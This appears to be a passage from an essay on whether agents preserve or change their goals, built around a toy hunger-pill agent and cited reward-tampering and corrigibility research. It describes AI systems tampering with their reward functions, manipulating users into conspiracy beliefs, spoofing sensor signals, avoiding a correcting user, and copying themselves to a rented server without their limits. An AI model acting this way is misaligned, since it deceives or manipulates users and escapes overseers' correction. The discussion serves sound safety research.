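| 24 hours, by felt hunger | 40 | 60 |
| 24 hours, by today's rule | 40 | −90 |

Over four hours, an agent that scores by felt hunger would give up up to 3 points to get the pill, while one that scores by today's rule would give up 2 to avoid it. Keramati and Gutkin's reward has the same ambiguity. With the squared drive, an animal at level 4 with a set point of 10 gets a reward of 36 for eating until it reaches 10. If the reward is calculated from the set point in force at each moment, lowering the set point to 4 also gives a reward of 36, without any food.

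Scoring by felt hunger can favour more hunger. Without the hunger penalty, the agent's best four hours are worth 11.5 and taking the pill is worth only 10, so it would refuse the pill. It would prefer one that doubled its hunger, because it could then rest for three hours and eat at hunger 8, for a total of 15.5. The government in Ljungqvist and Uhlig's model, which destroyed consumption to lower people's habits, also manipulated a drive to raise the score.

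*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this choice of standard for AI systems that can change what their users want. It calls scoring by the preferences a person has at the time real-time reward, and scoring by the preferences they start with initial reward. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Under real-time reward, the first one scores −100 because he dislikes them, but it converts him, and each later one scores 100. A system that maximises real-time reward will convert him if it has at least three steps. One that maximises initial reward will leave him alone, but if Bob had started as a believer, it would convert him back whenever he lost his belief.

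Adding hunger to the agent's state turned a changing reward into a fixed one. But Carroll and colleagues point out that including changing preferences in the state does not settle which of them should be used to evaluate each moment.

### Today's rule or today's level

An agent could also judge the future by its present level of hunger. This would be a serious mistake for an engineer to build in. At hunger 1, a meal is worth 1 and rest 2.5, and an agent that applied these values to all four hours would regard its later meal as a waste. It would take the pill to stop itself from eating, because four hours of rest would be worth 10 and its normal routine only 8.5. (The hunger penalty is the same every hour on this view, so it makes no difference.)

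At hunger 3, the same agent would want to stay hungry. It values every future meal at 3, but it foresees that after eating it will rest for two hours before it wants another. Its next four hours are worth 11, whereas a pill that fixed its hunger at 3 would let it eat every hour, for a total of 12. Protecting the present level of a drive therefore removes the satiation that protecting the rule would preserve. An engineer who wants the agent to keep stopping when it is full must treat hunger as part of the situation and only the rule as the goal.

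### Which agents would take the pill?

Two properties largely determine how an agent responds to a change in its goals: whether it foresees how the change will affect its later choices, and which goals it uses to judge the result. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use them to distinguish several kinds of agent. If sₜ is the state at time t and θₜ the reward function then in force, a standard reinforcement learning agent at time k maximises the expected value of

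Σ R(sₜ; θₜ),

while a current-function agent maximises the expected value of

Σ R(sₜ; θₖ),

so it judges every later state by the function it has now. Current-function agents differ in whether they expect a new function to change their later actions. The table applies these distinctions to the pill, taking today's rule as the current function.

| Agent | Value of refusing | Value of taking | Choice |
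|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7 | 10 | takes the pill |
| Current-function, foresees changed actions | 7 | 5 | refuses |
| Current-function, ignores changed actions | 7 | 7 | indifferent |

The agent in the last row plans as though it will still eat at hour 3 after taking the pill. But at hour 3 it isn't hungry, so it rests and ends up with 5 by today's rule.

Everitt and colleagues show why someone might want to build such an agent. In their grid world, the designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user will correct the function if the agent walks past, and the agent can also reach switches that change it. The standard agent uses the switches to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both. The agent that foresees how a changed reward function would alter its actions avoids the user and collects rocks. The agent that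 ignores this effect lets the user correct it and collects diamonds, though the same indifference leaves it open to a harmful pill.

A myopic agent would also take the pill for a penny or refuse it for a penny, but for a simpler reason. The pill acts only from the next hour, which the agent doesn't care about. Myopia doesn't protect against a pill that works at once, however. At hunger 3, eating is worth 1.5 after the hunger penalty, while taking an instant pill and resting is worth 2.5, so a myopic agent that scores by felt hunger takes the pill. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system that looks only one step ahead and shows clickbait for the immediate reward, whereas a system with a longer horizon avoids clickbait because users would lose trust.

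The prediction that a farsighted agent will preserve its reward function assumes that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions, carries no information about what will happen, and is not something the agent cares about in itself. Hunger can violate all three assumptions. If partners trust an agent more when they can see that it is well fed, it may reduce its hunger to win their cooperation. Hunger also carries information about the agent's body, which is a further reason to keep it. And an agent that dislikes feeling hungry, apart from any need for food, has a reason to get rid of its hunger.

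In an earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine a chess program that finds a bug through which it can change its own utility function. If it judges each future position by the function it will have then, its best move is to install one that gives every position the maximum score. It might then act only to survive and keep receiving that score. A program that doesn't account for how changing its function would affect its later moves is indifferent between keeping the function and replacing it, and may damage itself by accident. A program that predicts this effect and judges future positions by its present function keeps playing chess, because it would win fewer games if it changed the function.

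Hibbard had already proved, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent of this last kind would not change its utility function, assuming it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues removed that assumption in 2016. Their agent may modify itself even when it gains nothing, but any new policy it adopts serves its original goals just as well.

The same distinction applies to Forethought's AI. An AI with CARA preferences can keep them after reflecting on long runs of gambles, but it could still have reason to change them if it judges its wealth by whatever utility function it will have later. Such an AI could increase the utility of the same $100 from 0.63 to 0.99995 by raising α from 0.01 to 0.1.

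### A pill that hides hunger

A pill might block the agent's signal of how long it has gone without food, without changing its goals. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, in which the reward function stays the same but receives false information. For example, a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver could use the bug to appear to have reached its destination, and stop driving.

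Current-function agents are also vulnerable to this, because the present function can give a high score to a false signal. One solution is to calculate the reward from what the agent believes about the world. An agent that remembers taking the pill knows at hour 3 that it has gone three hours without food, even though it feels no hunger. If its reward depends on that belief, it gains nothing by hiding the signal. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has enough evidence to keep them accurate.

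By contrast, an agent that judges by its hunger signal and one that judges by its beliefs would both welcome a pill that really nourished the body. To design an agent that refuses the pills it should, an engineer has to specify what the drive is for.

### Is today's standard the right one?

Protecting current desires can be as unreasonable as abandoning them. Forrester (2024), in *The desire machine*, imagines a machine that makes people want everything that actually happens. If we judge a change of desire by the new desires, everyone should enter the machine, because nobody inside is ever disappointed. People inside also lose any motivation to act. But if we judge by the old desires, almost every change looks like a mistake, including giving up the ambitions we had at age five.

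Requiring a person's new desires to fit coherently with the old ones doesn't solve the problem, since adult desires are often not a coherent extension of childhood ones. Forrester proposes that satisfying a desire does a person more good when its object is more worthwhile. He is asking what is good for a person, but his answer also suggests how to judge the pill. Hunger is worth keeping in a body that needs food but would be pointless in a machine that runs on electricity.

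Judging choices by today's preferences can even favor a choice that removes those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants most of all to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate being one. An assistant that follows his initial wishes will push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing a change only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. This would rule out the pill, because by today's rule the agent scores 7 without it and 5 with it, even though an agent that had lost its hunger would score the same two histories 7.5 and 10. The requirement is safe but often permits only inaction. They compared eight standards, including this one, and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious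 to be practical.

### Could an agent build a successor without its limits?

An agent that keeps its own drives might still build another agent without them. Critics of limited goals imagine an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. Building a fortress around the bin would be too much work for it. But it could rent a server, copy its own code there and delete from the copy the part that makes it dislike effort. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the chance that the bin holds 100 paperclips from 99.99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent.

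With the squared penalty used earlier, a 1 per cent chance of losing one paperclip reduces the AI's expected utility by 0.01. If the effort of guarding the bin would reduce it by 0.02, the AI leaves the bin unguarded. If making a tireless copy would reduce it by 0.001 and the copy would remove almost all the risk, the AI gains about 0.009 by making it.

Defenders of drives reply that a drive is not a form of laziness, because its set point is part of the agent's goal, whereas laziness limits how hard the agent works towards that goal. The paperclip AI has a reason to remove its copy's laziness but no reason to remove the copy's target, because a copy that made 1,000 paperclips would incur a penalty of 810,000 by the original's standard. A farsighted agent with a set point should therefore build successors that share it.

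This answers only part of the objection, because the target limits the number of paperclips but not the size of the fortress. The defenders rely on the agent's other goals to limit the fortress. A successor should take into account any harm its walls do to those goals, and stop building once the effort would do more good elsewhere. They also argue that copying has a downside for the original, because people would hold it responsible for what its copy did. These replies work if the other goals cover the damage, or if people can trace the copy and impose a penalty that matters to the original.

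Copying can also remove the need to choose between drives. The food-and-rest agent leaves food alone for most of the day because it can't eat and rest at the same time. If a helper could feed it while it rested, it would do best to eat every hour. Each hour would then be worth 3 (2.5 for rest plus 1 for the meal, minus 0.5 for hunger), so four hours would be worth 12 instead of 7. The agent would eat four times as often, even though its drives were unchanged. If an agent holds back on one drive because another competes with it, being able to delegate may remove that restraint.

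Another obstacle to building a successor is that the new agent may not share its maker's goals. Accounts of AI catastrophe often assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes this assumption. If a faulty copy would leave the paperclip AI's bin ten paperclips off target, for a penalty of 100, a gain of 0.009 from a sound copy would justify making one only if the chance of a fault were below about one in 11,000. If the gain were 1,000, the AI would accept a chance of up to about 91 per cent.

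Diminishing returns therefore discourage an agent from creating risky successors when it is close to its targets. The effect is much weaker when the agent is far from its targets, because the possible gain is large, or when it can copy its goals reliably.

### Will advanced agents have fixed goals?

Some AI safety researchers doubt that advanced agents will have a planner built around an unchanging utility function. People's goals change as they learn and as their bodies change, and a person wholly devoted to one fixed aim is unusual and often dangerous. The comparison with people shows that capable agents can exist without fixed goals. Concluding that advanced AI will also lack them requires a reason to think that a greater ability to modify itself would not lead an agent to settle on one set of goals.

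A more detailed argument starts from how hard it is to write a utility function. If designers define a paperclip maker's utility by what its cameras show, paperclips out of view don't count, and a new sensor can make the definition useless. If they define it by the AI's internal model of the world, they have to know how a future AI will represent paperclips. On this view, designers will have to let the AI learn its utility from examples, and later experience can change what it has learnt.

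The argument makes it seem unlikely that designers will fix the utility function at the start, but it doesn't show that the function will stay open to change. Everitt and colleagues warned in 2016 that if learning changes an agent's utility function, an agent that foresees this and judges by its present function will want to stop learning. For the function to stay open, the agent must either fail to foresee the change or treat its present function as an uncertain estimate of something else, such as what its users want. Everitt and colleagues describe agents of this second kind, which seek out trustworthy corrections because the corrections give them information. Such an agent still has a fixed goal but is uncertain what the goal requires. It might also seek the information by undesirable means, such as forcibly interrogating its users.

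Researchers also disagree about what happens when a learnt function is applied to unfamiliar situations, where a planner tends to find plans that the function overrates. Some expect this to make the agent's behaviour incoherent and so limit what it can achieve. Others reply that a planner can pursue a mistaken function consistently, which would give the agent a strange goal instead of no goal. The first, more hopeful view holds only if the function's mistakes disrupt the agent's plans rather than merely redirect them.

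*Consequentialism & corrigibility* takes another approach, in which an AI may have stable preferences about more than future states. Its example is an AI that judges each plan by how many paperclips will result and by whether humans remain in control throughout. The AI would reject a plan to remove its concern for human control, or to build a successor without it, because humans would then lose control. It would also reject a plan to take control from people now and return it later, which an AI that cared only about the final state might accept. An engineer could protect a drive in the same way, by having the agent judge whether a plan keeps its appetites intact.

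Which plan the AI prefers depends on how it combines the two judgements. Suppose it scores each from 0 to 1 and averages them. A plan that keeps humans in control (1) and scores 0.6 for paperclips averages 0.8, while one that removes human control (0) and scores 1 for paperclips averages 0.5. But if the paperclip score had no upper limit, enough paperclips would outweigh the loss of control.

The proposal also needs a concept of human control that still holds when a powerful planner searches for exceptions. One commenter on the post objects that nobody has defined this concept mathematically, even for a toy environment. The post treats the problem as open and accepts that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them.

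Preferences that change over time do not by themselves make an agent willing to give them up. An agent might want diamonds in one age and paperclips in the next. It would still resist a change that made it want something else in either age, because it would then get less of what it now wants for that age. Similarly, the food-and-rest agent that scores by today's rule wants rest at hunger 1 and food at hunger 3, and it refuses the pill to protect both preferences. This argument requires the agent to judge what happens after the change by the standard it had before. A history utility can have a different standard built in. The agent that scores by felt hunger also maximises one fixed function over histories, but it takes the pill.
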